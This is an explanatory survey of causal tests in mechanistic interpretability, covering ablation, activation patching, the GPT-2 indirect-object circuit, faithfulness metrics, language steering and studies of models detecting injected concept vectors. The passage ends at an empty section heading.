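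The tests are still useful, as long as researchers do not mistake them for explanations. Anderson and Sternberg point out that petrol and the accelerator pedal look alike in a removal test, because a car will not run without either. Increasing each one shows the difference, since pressing the pedal harder makes the car go faster and filling the tank does not. They also describe researchers who looked for mechanisms without such tests. Biologists spent decades trying to explain cancer through changes in cell membranes and the cell's internal skeleton before genetic tests identified genes that can turn a cell cancerous. Researchers studying the body's daily clock spent years on genes and proteins whose levels rose and fell every day, but which turned out to be driven by the clock rather than part of it.

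## Testing sufficiency inside a neural network

A probe can mislead researchers in the same way as those clock proteins, because it may find information that the network never uses. Researchers can test what the network does use by removing a component, copying activations from one run into another, running part of the network alone, or pushing the activations in a chosen direction, and each test supports a different claim.

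### Information that a network holds but does not use

Language models usually do better on hard problems when they write out intermediate steps. A latent reasoning model instead feeds a list of numbers, taken from its own activations, back in as its next input several times before it answers. Researchers call each list a latent thought. Latent thoughts are not words, so people have tried to decode them, and the results looked impressive. When a model called Coconut had to follow links through a graph to reach a target, its thoughts seemed to hold several candidate paths at once and then narrow to the right one, as a breadth-first search would. When another model, CODI, worked on arithmetic problems, its thoughts seemed to contain the intermediate results.

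In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) trained both kinds of model from GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI language model, and compared them with controls. One control followed Coconut's training schedule but replaced its fed-back activations with learned placeholder tokens, so it lacked the loop that supposedly carried out the search. The same narrowing pattern appeared in this control. They then removed the latent thoughts and tested the models again.

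| Model and task | Accuracy with latent thoughts | Accuracy without them |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut, graph | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| CODI, graph | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Coconut, arithmetic | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| CODI, arithmetic | 41.8% | 25.6% |

Coconut's thoughts on the graph task were easy to read as a search, but deleting them made almost no difference to its performance. Deleting its thoughts on arithmetic removed most of its performance.

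Even if removing the latent thoughts has no effect, the model may use them when they are present and fall back on another route when they are not. Aswal and colleagues tested this by running each model on a problem with a different answer and copying in the latent thoughts from the original problem. On the graph task, this did nothing to restore the original output. On arithmetic, copying in all the thoughts together restored it better than copying in the whole prompt did, for both Coconut and CODI. These are small models and only two tasks, but the graph result is a clear case of information that a probe can read and the model does not need.

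### Removing a component and copying one in

Let M(x) be a score for the network's output on input x, and let a be the activations of one component. In an ablation, the researcher forces those activations to some other value ã, lets the rest of the network run as usual, and measures the change:

effect of ablation = M(x) − M(x | do(a = ã)).

The "do" means someone set the value from outside. If the score falls, the component was necessary for that part of the score, given the rest of the network.

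The result depends on the replacement value ã. Zero is the simplest choice, but it is arbitrary. Suppose a component's output always lies between 4.8 and 5.2. Setting it to 0 removes the small variation, which may carry the information of interest, but also removes a steady 5 that later layers may rely on. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over many inputs, here about 5, so it removes only what varies. Resample ablation replaces it with the component's output on another input, so it also keeps whatever the two inputs have in common.

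Activation patching uses a second input by design. Take the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". If we change the second "John" to "Mary", the prompt should continue with "John". A language model gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a raw score called a logit. If one token's logit is D higher than another's, that token is e^D times as likely. Suppose the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John" is +4 on the original prompt and −4 on the altered one.

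To test whether a component can restore the behaviour, the researcher runs the altered prompt and copies in that component's activations from the original. The result is

share restored = (patched score − altered score) / (original score − altered score).

If the patch raises the score from the altered prompt's baseline of −4 to +2, the share recovered is 6/8, or 75%, of the gap between the two prompts' scores. To test whether the component can break the behaviour, the researcher runs the original prompt and copies in activations from the altered one. If the score falls from +4 to +1, the patch has caused 3/8, or 37.5%, of the full drop to −4.

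Tests in the two directions can give different results, for the same reason as with the doorbell and the deposit box. If either of two components can do the job, restoring one repairs everything and breaking one does no harm. If the job needs both, restoring only one repairs nothing, while breaking one is enough to stop it. Joshi and colleagues note that in 2024 Heimersheim and Nanda recommended testing both directions.

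To find out whether a whole circuit is enough, the researcher ablates everything outside it and sees how much of the behaviour survives. Steering needs no second prompt. The researcher adds a direction v to a layer's activations h, with a strength α, and observes the output:

h′ = h + αv.

| Test | Positive result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | the behaviour weakens | the component is necessary, given the rest of the network | whether it is enough, and whether removing it harms everything else too |
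| Patching to restore | the behaviour returns | the component is enough to carry the difference between the two prompts | whether other components could do the same |
| Patching to break | the behaviour fails | the behaviour depends on what the component carries | whether it works without help |
| Running a circuit alone | the behaviour survives | the circuit is enough, given the replacement values and whatever was left running | whether the full network relies on anything else |
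| Steering | the behaviour appears | adding the direction is enough, at that strength | whether the network uses the direction when nobody adds it |

### The indirect-object circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) made the best-known attempt to isolate a circuit in a language model. They studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like the one about Mary and John, where the right answer is the indirect object, the person who receives something. They filled 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. Over 100,000 examples, the logit of the right name was on average 3.56 higher than that of the wrong one, a difference that makes the right name about 35 times as likely. The model ranked the right name higher 99.3% of the time.

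That last figure does not account for other words the model might prefer, and the right name had an average probability of only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses the task and reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model. The gap may come from different prompts or stricter scoring, but the size of the "full" effect also depends on how it is defined.

GPT-2 Small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. An attention head copies information from some positions in the text to others. Wang and colleagues looked for the heads responsible by working backwards from the output. They replaced one head's activations with those from a sentence containing three unrelated names, let the change reach only a chosen destination, and noted which replacements lowered the right name's lead. Having found the heads that affected the output directly, they looked for the heads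 that affected those. They arrived at 26 heads, which they claim carry out a simple procedure:

1. Some heads detect that a name has already appeared. In the example, they respond at the second "John".
2. Four heads pass this on to the end of the sentence, where it steers the next group away from "John".
3. Three heads, called Name Movers, copy the remaining name to the output.

The rest of the 26 heads support these steps, stand in for the Name Movers, or lower the score of the correct name. Wang and colleagues had evidence for the heads' roles as well as their effects. They calculated what each Name Mover would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five candidates more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

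"Interpretability in the Wild" tested whether the circuit was enough by replacing the output of every other head with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. The right name's lead over the wrong one fell from 3.56 to 3.10 logits, so the circuit kept 87% of the full model's performance. That percentage is measured from a baseline of zero, where the model would have no preference between the names.

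Two background conditions helped the circuit reach 87%. The averages preserved the information that the sentence was about to end in a name, so the circuit only had to choose which one. Each layer also has a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which transforms the information at each position. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs running and said little about what they contribute. When they removed every MLP after the first layer, the model could not do the task. The 26 heads are therefore sufficient in roughly the same way as Avery's DNA, which was tested in a broth that nobody had fully analysed.

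The account of the mechanism also led to a successful prediction. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, it should make more errors when both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle, and the model then ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated John's name instead, the rate was only 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have found such examples without knowing about the circuit.

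### A score that depends on the ablation

The 87% comes from one way of running the test. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, kept the circuit the same and varied the procedure. The score is

faithfulness = (score of the circuit alone / score of the full model) × 100%.

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections between heads but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, the score was much higher, with a median well over 100% in the version closest to the original hypothesis. A score can exceed 100% when the ablation removes parts of the network that work against the right answer, much as Yamanaka's ten genes produced more colonies than all 24. Replacing mean ablation with resample ablation lowered the scores, although the difference was statistically significant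 only for whole heads. Ablating heads at every position in the sentence, rather than only where the circuit does not use them, also lowered the scores. Even the number of sentences used to calculate the averages affected the scores.

So did the order of the arithmetic. Wang and colleagues averaged the scores over all prompts and then divided. The alternative is to calculate a percentage for each prompt and average the percentages, which gave much higher results. A made-up example with two prompts shows how this can happen:

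| | Full model's lead | Circuit's lead | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 80% |
| Prompt 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 200% |
| Average | 2.75 | 2.5 | 91% if averaged first, 140% if averaged last |

The percentages for real prompts varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of per cent. A circuit can therefore match the model well on average while greatly overshooting it on some sentences and falling far short on others. Miller and colleagues want researchers to report a circuit's worst-case performance as well as its average.

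Some of these choices have a correct answer. For example, a circuit made of connections should be tested by ablating connections. But Miller and colleagues show that not all of them do, using tiny networks that a program had compiled from known instructions, so that their workings were already known. One of these networks calculates what fraction of the characters so far are the letter x. It has a connection that carries only each character's position in the text. Positions are the same for every text, so resample ablation leaves that information in place and the connection looks unnecessary. Zero ablation destroys the information, so the connection looks essential. Three automatic methods for finding circuits had seemed to make errors on such networks. They made none when the correct circuit was defined as the one that resample ablation required, which was the kind of ablation the methods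 themselves relied on.

The choice of ablation therefore partly determines which question the experiment answers. Zero ablation tests what the model needs to produce the right name, including whatever makes it produce a name at all, while mean ablation tests what it needs to pick the right name once a name is due. Wang and colleagues' figure is a fair answer to the second question, but it isn't the percentage of the behaviour that people understand.

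Other circuits have had mixed results too. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* tested whether six circuits from earlier research preserved the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour was confined to them, and whether they contained anything superfluous. The circuits that researchers had built into a model by hand passed, while those discovered in trained models passed to varying degrees.

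### Backups and dormant pathways

Wang and colleagues had themselves found a reason not to rely on the 87%. When they removed all three Name Movers at once, they were surprised that the right name's lead fell by only 5%. Other heads, which do not normally copy the name to the output, had begun to do so. They called the eight most influential of these heads Backup Name Movers. They guessed that the backups arose because training had randomly switched off parts of the network, which would favour networks that still work when a part is missing, but they did not test this.

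The Name Movers do most of the copying whenever they are present, but someone who relied only on ablation would have concluded that they hardly matter. Ablation measures what the network cannot do without, which may be much less than what it ordinarily uses. Wang and colleagues found the heads with a method that avoids part of this problem, because it lets a change reach the output directly without letting other heads respond.

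Backups also make it hard to know whether a circuit is complete. In the earlier example of two components that each copy the input, a circuit containing either one reproduces the behaviour perfectly and leaves out half of what the network does. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the same set of heads K from both the circuit C and the full model M and compared what was left:

incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|,

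where F is the average lead of the right name. If the circuit contains everything the model uses, the two should get worse together, whatever K is.

"Interpretability in the Wild" also compares the 26-head circuit with a smaller one that leaves out the backup heads and the heads that lower the right name's score. Running alone, the smaller circuit came within 0.1 of the full model, while the 26-head circuit was 0.46 short, so the smaller one looked better by that measure. But when a whole group of heads, such as the Name Movers, was removed from both the smaller circuit and the full model, the full model did much better because it still had its backups.

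The 26-head circuit matched the full model well when Wang and colleagues knocked out the same heads from both, choosing the heads at random or by group. They then had a program search for the most damaging sets of heads, and for some of these the circuit and the model differed by as much as 3.09. That gap is 87% of the original lead, which by coincidence is also the share of the model's performance that the intact circuit keeps. So the circuit can perform well when intact and still miss nearly all of what the model does when certain heads are knocked out. Most of the sets the program found mixed heads from several groups, and the researchers could not say what the sets had in common.

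A patch can go wrong in the opposite way, by producing a behaviour through a route that the network does not normally use. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described this problem for patches that change only part of a component's activations. Suppose u and w are two of the numbers in a layer. The value of u is +1 when the answer is "Mary" and −1 when it is "John", so a probe would find the answer in u, but no later layer responds to u. Later layers do respond to w, but w is a dormant pathway because it is 0 for both answers and so normally makes no difference.

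Now suppose that a researcher patches along the diagonal between them, the direction (1, 1)/√2, copying from a "Mary" sentence into a "John" sentence:

1. The activations are (1, 0) in the "Mary" sentence and (−1, 0) in the "John" sentence, so they differ by (2, 0).
2. The part of that difference that lies along the diagonal is (1, 1).
3. Adding it to the "John" sentence gives (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).

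The patch has changed w from 0 to 1, a value it never has in ordinary use. If w pushes the output towards "Mary", the patch will succeed and the researcher will conclude that the diagonal carries the answer, even though no ordinary sentence produces its effect this way. A simple check in this case is to copy both numbers in full, which gives (1, 0), leaves w at 0 and does not change the output. When patching part of a component works and patching all of it does not, the success probably depends on a pathway that the patch switched on.

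### Steering a model into another language

Steering has the same weakness, since any large change to a model's activations may have some effect. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, dealt with this better than most when testing whether a single direction determines which language a model writes in. For each layer of two small models, Qwen 3.5-2B and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, he used activations from 20,000 pairs of English and Chinese sentences to find the direction along which the two languages differed most clearly. He then added that direction to the models' activations while they answered English prompts.

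As a control, he added random vectors of the same length. In a layer with 2,048 numbers, a random vector is almost at right angles to any given direction, so only about 2% of its length would lie along the language axis. If vector length alone were enough to make the model switch languages, the random vectors would do it too.

| Qwen 3.5-2B, layer 18 | Language axis | Random direction |
|---|---|---|
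| English prompt, pushed towards Chinese: share of Chinese characters | 0.994 | 0.027 |
| Chinese prompt, pushed towards English: share of Chinese characters | 0.001 | 0.866 |

Without steering, the shares were 0.000 for English prompts and 0.890 for Chinese ones, so steering in random directions barely changed them. Srivastav also measured repetition, because a model that only repeats one Chinese character would score perfectly on this test. Steering in the last layer often made the model repeat itself, but steering in several earlier layers did not. Steering also worked between English and Spanish, which share an alphabet, so the direction does more than switch scripts. In Llama's late layers, random directions also caused some drift between languages, which weakens the evidence from those layers.

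This is strong evidence that the direction is sufficient to change the language. It is less clear that the models use it in the same way on their own. In the layer 18 test, the push was five times the average distance between English and Chinese along the axis, further than an ordinary Chinese sentence would lie. A random direction is also a weak control, since most random directions probably affect nothing in particular. A direction that separates formal from casual writing would have been a stronger one. Srivastav's statement that steering preserves meaning is too generous. In one of his examples, the unsteered model discusses a doctor's remark about diabetes, while the steered one asks in Spanish what the question is about.

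He also tested necessity by removing the part of the activations that lay along the axis. At Qwen's last layer, this cut the share of Chinese characters from 0.890 to 0.176, and the model mostly answered in English. In the early and middle layers, it had no effect. Srivastav takes this to mean that the output language is determined in the late layers. Later layers may instead be able to rebuild the signal from other information, much as the backup heads replaced the Name Movers, and ablation alone does not show which explanation is right.

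### Control and mechanism

A patch or steering vector that works gives researchers a way to control a behaviour, but the mechanism may lie elsewhere, just as moving a clock's hands is enough to change the time it shows even though the hands don't keep the time. Joshi and colleagues apply this distinction to any such intervention, and it underlies their warning about refusal.

The argument is based on Judea Pearl's division of causal questions into three levels. Questions of association ask whether two things go together, for example whether some activations predict that a model will refuse a request. Questions of intervention ask whether changing one thing changes another. Counterfactual questions ask what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence from one level does not settle questions at the next. A probe gives evidence about association, while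 patching and steering give evidence about the effects of intervention.

According to Joshi and colleagues, a successful patch shows that changing a set of components changes the output on average over the prompts tested. Calling that set *the* mechanism also implies that the behaviour needs it and that no other set would work, and the patch supports neither claim. A steering vector may mix several concepts, be one of many that work, or rely on a shortcut the model does not normally take. To show that a model has an internal variable for honesty, researchers would need further evidence, such as that the same direction works on quite different inputs and does not affect unrelated behaviour.

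This seems right about mechanisms, but the claim that counterfactuals are "largely unverifiable" is harder to accept in full. A researcher can easily check what ablating a component would have done on a given prompt by running the network again with that component ablated. Counterfactuals about concepts are harder to check. To find out whether a model would have refused if it had been more honest, a researcher has to know which change to the activations counts as making it more honest.

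Joshi and colleagues also checked how often researchers claim more than their methods can show. They had language models label 186 claims from 50 papers, and about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. The labels depend on how one interprets words such as "encodes", and Joshi and colleagues call the work a pilot study.

In a related audit, *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) argue that interpretability researchers should state the assumptions under which their data would show that one thing causes another, as economists usually have to. They list three assumptions for activation patching: that the circuit includes every pathway involved, that the patch does not switch on a dormant pathway, and that the score measures the behaviour of interest.

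They examined ten well-known papers and found that none had a section stating such assumptions. Six discussed them in part, and four did not. Five treated a good score as support for a causal claim without saying what had to be true for the score to support it, three did so with some caveats, and two kept the score and the causal claim separate. In a larger sample of 30 papers, two people judged that between 19 and 26 treated a good score as support in this way, depending on how their disagreements were settled. None of the 30 had a section on assumptions.

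The result for the ten papers is more useful than the one for the 30. In the larger sample the judges read only titles, abstracts and publication details, where nobody would expect a section on assumptions, so we learn little from their finding none. They also agreed only weakly on whether a paper had disclosed any assumptions. Lin and Liu are also unfair to the indirect-object circuit, one of their main examples. They give it 10 heads when it has 26, and say that Wang and colleagues never engaged with the possibility of parallel pathways. In fact, Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads, devised a test for missing pathways and reported that their circuit failed the hardest version of it. They tested their most important assumption, even though they had no section headed "assumptions". Requiring such a section would make assumptions easier to find, but it could also reward authors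 who list them and test none.

### Grading a claim

Because no single test settles whether a circuit is the mechanism, several groups have proposed ways of combining the evidence. One of the more detailed is Mechanistic Validity, a website last updated in May 2026 whose main pages name no authors. It avoids giving a circuit a single number. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* sets out five grades instead:

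| Grade | Main evidence required |
|---|---|
| Proposed | a precise claim that could turn out false, and at least one measurement |
| Causally suggestive | removing the components weakens the behaviour more than removing as many random ones |
| Mechanistically supported | the components are also enough, and removing them affects this behaviour much more than others |
| Triangulated | methods with different assumptions agree, and the result holds for new prompts or another size of model |
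| Validated | the function of every component is known, and a new numerical prediction has succeeded |

A claim must meet every condition for a grade, so an excellent result on one test cannot make up for a missing result on another. There are two further verdicts, one for claims that the evidence contradicts and one for cases where the evidence fits several explanations equally well. The site illustrates the second with a circuit that completes the documentation of computer programs. The circuit might track which variable is which, or it might copy from a fixed position. The patching results fit both explanations, and nobody has run the prompts that would distinguish them.

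This arrangement matches the evidence in this field quite well. It separates necessity from sufficiency and requires an early comparison with random components. But the grades are hard to apply consistently, even for the people who wrote them. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 2* calls the indirect-object circuit causally suggestive and leaves its sufficiency open, but Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* says that the circuit passes on sufficiency, subject to the ablation method, and puts it close to the next grade. Mechanistic Validity's *The Five Validity Types* says that no published paper has reached the top grade, while the page on verdicts puts a small network that does modular arithmetic there.

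The site's figures also need checking against the original papers. The 87% is how much performance remained when Wang and colleagues removed everything except the circuit. The case study describes it this way under sufficiency, but in other places describes it as the drop in performance from removing the circuit. The sample verdict for the same circuit gives effect sizes that do not appear in the main text of Wang and colleagues' paper.

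Other proposals from 2026 overlap with this one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, includes its own evaluation framework with five dimensions. In *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, Bugaud proposes that researchers register a prediction before generating the test data, intervene at several strengths with proper controls, and then test whether the claim holds on unfamiliar inputs. Testing several strengths would have helped with the language axis, where the strength of the push matters so much. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) offers a tool that uses a language model to check a written account of a circuit against a list of basic requirements. Such a tool can detect that a paper reports no random control, but judging whether a reported control is good would be much harder.

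## A worked case: language models that report an injected concept

Researchers usually add a steering vector to a model's activations to change what it writes. In October 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described another use in *Signs of introspection in large language models*. A researcher added the vector for a concept such as bread and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. The model sometimes said yes and named the concept. Nobody knew how this worked. Over the following year, several groups reproduced the effect in other models, tried to explain it away, and looked for its mechanism.

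### Lindsey's experiment

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested nine Claude models with 50 randomly chosen words. The experiment had four steps:

1. To make the vector for "bread", he asked the model to talk about bread, recorded one layer's activations just before it replied, and subtracted the average for other words.
2. He told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its activations and would do so on half the trials.
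3. He added the vector at the same layer and asked whether the model detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about.
4. Another language model graded the reply. To succeed, the reply had to be coherent, say yes, name the right concept, and say yes before naming it.

The order in the last step matters because naming the concept is easy. A vector for bread makes a model more likely to write "bread" whatever the question, and a model that had already written about bread could work out from its own words that something was wrong. It is harder to explain why a model would say yes before naming the concept, since nothing about bread suggests an injection.

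Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, succeeded on about 20% of trials when Lindsey injected the vector at the best strength, about two thirds of the way through the layers. In 100 trials without a vector, it never claimed to detect one. A model with a 3% false-positive rate would have about a 5% chance of making no false claims in 100 trials, so the true rate could still be that high, but it is very unlikely to be near 20%. By the measures used earlier for Yamanaka's genes, the vector had a probability of sufficiency of about 20% and a probability of necessity of 100%.

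Most failures were simple denials, though a denial could still show the vector's influence. With the "ocean" vector, one reply denied any injected thought and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." At high strengths, the replies became incoherent.

Lindsey also ran several controls. He injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, and this did not make the model say yes more often. In case the model was saying yes only so that it could mention bread, he told it that it could talk about any concept if it detected nothing. The success rate was still 18%. Random vectors had to be much larger before the model reported anything, and even then it did so in only 9 of 100 trials. But concept vectors with their signs reversed worked about as well as the originals. A reversed vector for bread has no obvious meaning, and the words the model named had no clear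 pattern. This suggested that the model might be responding to any disturbance of its activations, regardless of its meaning.

Lindsey did not look for the mechanism and warned that it might be "rather shallow and narrowly specialized". For a report to count as introspection, he wrote, it must be accurate, depend on the internal state it describes, and not rely on the model reading its own output. It must also come from a representation of the state itself, such as "a thought about bread", and not just from a tendency to write "bread". He did not claim to have shown this last condition directly.

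### Whether steering makes the model say yes to anything

The simplest rival explanation is that any large disturbance makes a model more likely to say yes. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Victor Godet tested this on Mistral-22B in 2025. Injecting a vector made "yes" more likely by a similar amount whether he asked the model about injected thoughts or asked if it believed that 1 + 1 = 3.

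Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, measured the same bias more thoroughly in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. For each question they calculated

shift = (logit of yes − logit of no, with the vector) − (logit of yes − logit of no, without it).

They compared the shift for a question about injected thoughts with the shift for questions such as whether the Moon is made of green cheese, at 40 combinations of layer and strength. The correlation was 0.999 and the average difference was only −0.006 logits, so the general push towards yes accounted for the whole effect. The average difference was needed as well because two shifts can correlate perfectly even if one is always twice the other.

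Even so, the model had some access to the injection. Hahami and colleagues showed it ten sentences, injected a vector into one, and asked which. A bias towards answering yes cannot help a model pick the right sentence. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model was right 16.8% of the time on average across all the layers and strengths they tried, compared with 10% for guessing, and it was always right at the best combination of layer and strength. A 1-billion-parameter model did no better than guessing until they trained it on examples of its own disturbed activations, after which it averaged 60.6%. The yes-or-no question had therefore been a poor test of what the small models could report.

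The general push affects larger models less. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither model reported a thought without an injection, and injection rarely changed their answers to simple questions where the answer was obviously "no".

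They then tried questions much closer to the original one. They told Qwen that on half the trials they would give it the sensation of having hands, and asked if it could feel them. With a strong vector injected at layer 30, it said yes 29% of the time. It said yes in 16.3% of coherent replies when asked, in the same format, whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. At many layers, a steered model was about as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself.

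These results weaken any control that uses only factual questions. A model has strong evidence that the Moon is not made of cheese, so a small push towards yes won't change its answer, but it has much less evidence about its own activations. At the layers where Lederman and Mahowald did their later experiments, the detection rate for injected thoughts was still higher than the rate of yes answers to any of the false questions. Some of the effect therefore survives these controls, but a bias towards yes on questions of this sort accounts for part of the detection rate at those layers, and perhaps all of it at others.

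### Whether the model infers it from odd text

Steering might also make the conversation itself surprising to the model. A vector for bread raises the probability the model assigns to text about bread, but the researcher's message is about neural networks. The model could infer from this mismatch that something is wrong. An earlier version of Lederman and Mahowald's paper examined this idea, called probability matching. According to Macar and colleagues, that version found that the idea could account for only some of the behaviour.

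Asking a steered model about another model seemed like a good way to test whether it has direct access to its own state. If it relies on how odd the text looks, it should also say yes when asked whether a concept was injected into another model in the same conversation. If it has direct access, it should say yes only about itself. At some early layers, Qwen said yes far more often about itself than about the other model, which Lederman and Mahowald took as evidence of direct access.

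Lederman and Mahowald later noticed that the prompt about the other model was much longer than the one about Qwen. When they wrote equally long prompts about Qwen itself, the detection rate at those layers fell to about the same level as for the other model, so prompt length explained most of the difference. They then wrote a short prompt about another model, "Chat". Qwen said yes about Chat much more often than it had about the model in the long prompt, though often still less than it did about itself. They say this leaves some support for direct access, but they are less confident of it than before.

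In another experiment they replaced the model's opening "Ok" with the concept word, so that it seemed to have said "Bread" for no reason. Without a steering vector, neither model then claimed to detect an injected thought, so odd text alone is not enough to produce a false report. But this control does not rule out probability matching, which needs a mismatch between the text and a *steered* model's expectations. Probability matching is hard to test by changing the prompt alone, because the vector that creates the mismatch also creates the state that the model may be reading directly.

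### Whether detection depends on the concept

Saying that a vector is present and naming its concept may also be separate abilities. Lederman and Mahowald found that Qwen reported an injected thought in up to 53.9% of coherent trials, depending on the layer, but never named the right concept in more than 13.9%. Of its 4,733 specific wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". Llama's most common wrong guess was also "apple", at 21.3%. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that detection is content-agnostic, meaning that the models detect something unusual without identifying what it is. On this view, a right answer comes from the vector itself, which keeps making the concept's word more likely as the model writes.

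Three of their other results fit this explanation:

- When they stopped the injection just before the reply, detection hardly changed, but at later layers the model mentioned the right concept much less often.
- Starting the conversation with the concept word increased correct naming more than it increased detection.
- Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into a reply, while right ones took between about 15 and 43 words, depending on the layer.

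They also point out that the wrong guesses were unrelated to the injected concepts, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. They had told the grading model to be very lenient, accepting "weather" for "lightning", for example. It therefore seldom marked a related guess wrong, and the remaining wrong guesses were bound to look unrelated. The huge number of "apple" guesses is better evidence, since lenient grading could not have produced it.

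Content-agnostic detection can still be easier for some concepts than for others. In Macar and colleagues' experiments, one model reported the vector for "trees" 97% of the time and never reported the vector for "monuments". A vector's size and direction can affect whether the model detects it, even if the detection carries no information about what the vector means.

### A signal that the answer hides

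All these studies depend on what the model says, and a model may carry more information than its answer shows. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, tested this with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They fixed the text of the first part of a conversation in advance, injected a vector only while the model processed that part, and removed it before asking the question. The model had to use what remained in the stored activations from the earlier text, because it had no steered writing of its own to infer from and the vector was no longer present.

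With a plain prompt, the vector raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%, and a researcher could easily have concluded there was no effect. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues then added a passage explaining how a model could access its earlier activations, along with the summary of Lindsey's paper. The probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% with a vector and only 0.8% without one. Random noise of the same size had almost no effect.

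They also used the logit lens, which applies a model's final step to an earlier layer's activations to see what word the model would give if it stopped there. After an injection, the probability of "yes" became very high around layers 58 to 62, then fell sharply in the last two or three layers, so the signal was there even when the model answered no. Lederman and Mahowald found a similar pattern in their models.

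The 39.9% is good evidence that this model can distinguish injected from untouched conversations, but it is not a stable measure of how well, because it comes from one of 24 combinations of prompts and background texts. A vaguer question, about whether some concept seemed salient, worked without the explanatory passage. In Llama-3.3-70B, that passage lowered average accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing. In the controls, the vector hardly changed answers to plain factual questions, but it raised the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 percentage points on questions that models often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids.

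Pearson-Vogel and colleagues could also often tell from the activations which of nine concepts they had injected. This seems to contradict the content-agnostic explanation, but Lederman and Mahowald reply that the information may persist without contributing to detection. Their reply is strong because the best naming result came from a prompt under which detection was no better than chance. As with probes, settling the question requires intervening on the parts that produce the report.

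### Testing robustness before mechanism

Macar and colleagues, whose team includes Lindsey, first checked how far the effect extended, working mainly with 500 concepts and Gemma3-27B, an open model from Google. The model made no false claims with the original prompt, with one that offered another way to mention a concept, or with a sceptical one that said injections were rare. Reversing the roles in the dialogue lowered the detection rate but still produced no false claims. The effect is robust across ordinary ways of asking the question, but when they asked the model to write a story about an AI reporting its internal state, it made things up.

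They then tested the base model, the version trained only to predict text, before the further training that turns it into an assistant.

| Gemma3-27B | Reports a thought when there is a vector | Reports a thought when there is none |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.5–41.7% | 42.3% |
| Assistant | about 39% | 0% |

A team that counted only correct reports would have judged the two versions equally good, even though the base model's answers did not depend on whether anyone had injected a vector.

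Macar and colleagues used OLMo-3.1-32B, whose makers publish copies from each stage of training, to find out which kind of training lets a model detect an injected concept. The copy saved after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, could not tell injected trials from others. The first that could was the copy saved after direct preference optimisation, a form of preference training in which the model sees pairs of answers and learns to make the better one more likely relative to the worse. The team confirmed this by training the fine-tuned copy further in several ways.

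| Further training | Detection rate minus false-positive rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Preference training | +14.4 |
| Imitating only the better answers | −13.5 |
| Imitating only the worse answers | −16.2 |
| Preference training with better and worse reversed | −21.8 |

The ability to report an injected concept seems to depend on the contrast between better and worse answers, because imitating the better answers alone did not help. The topic made little difference. Training on any one subject was enough to produce some ability, and leaving out any one subject did not remove it. Macar and colleagues do not know why learning to prefer some answers to others teaches a model to report changes to its activations.

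### Swapping parts of the vectors

Detection might still depend on a simple accident. Perhaps some concept vectors happen to point partly in a direction that makes Gemma say yes. To test this, Macar and colleagues divided the concepts into 242 that Gemma usually detected and 258 that it seldom did, and found the direction d between the averages of the two groups. They then split each vector v into a part along d and a remainder r:

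v = (v·d)d + r.

The researchers replaced each vector's component along d with that of a concept from the other group. In a separate test, they kept that component and replaced the rest of the vector with the other concept's.

| | Original detection rate | Part along d swapped | Remainder swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually detected | 66.1% | 39.0% | 44.4% |
| Seldom detected | 8.8% | 34.2% | 32.8% |

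Swapping either the part of the vector along the direction d or the remainder between the two groups moved the rate between 38% and 47% of the way to the other group's, so both parts affect the rate. If only d mattered, swapping the part along it would have exchanged the groups' rates of 66.1% and 8.8%, and swapping the remainder would have changed nothing.

A second test used opposite vectors. If A and B are the vectors for two concepts, A − B and B − A point in opposite directions, so at most one of them can push the model along a single direction towards yes. Gemma reported both for 23.3% of the pairs of usually detected concepts. This agrees with Lindsey's results for reversed vectors and rules out the simplest version of the yes-bias explanation, in which every vector acts along that single direction.

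### The proposed circuit

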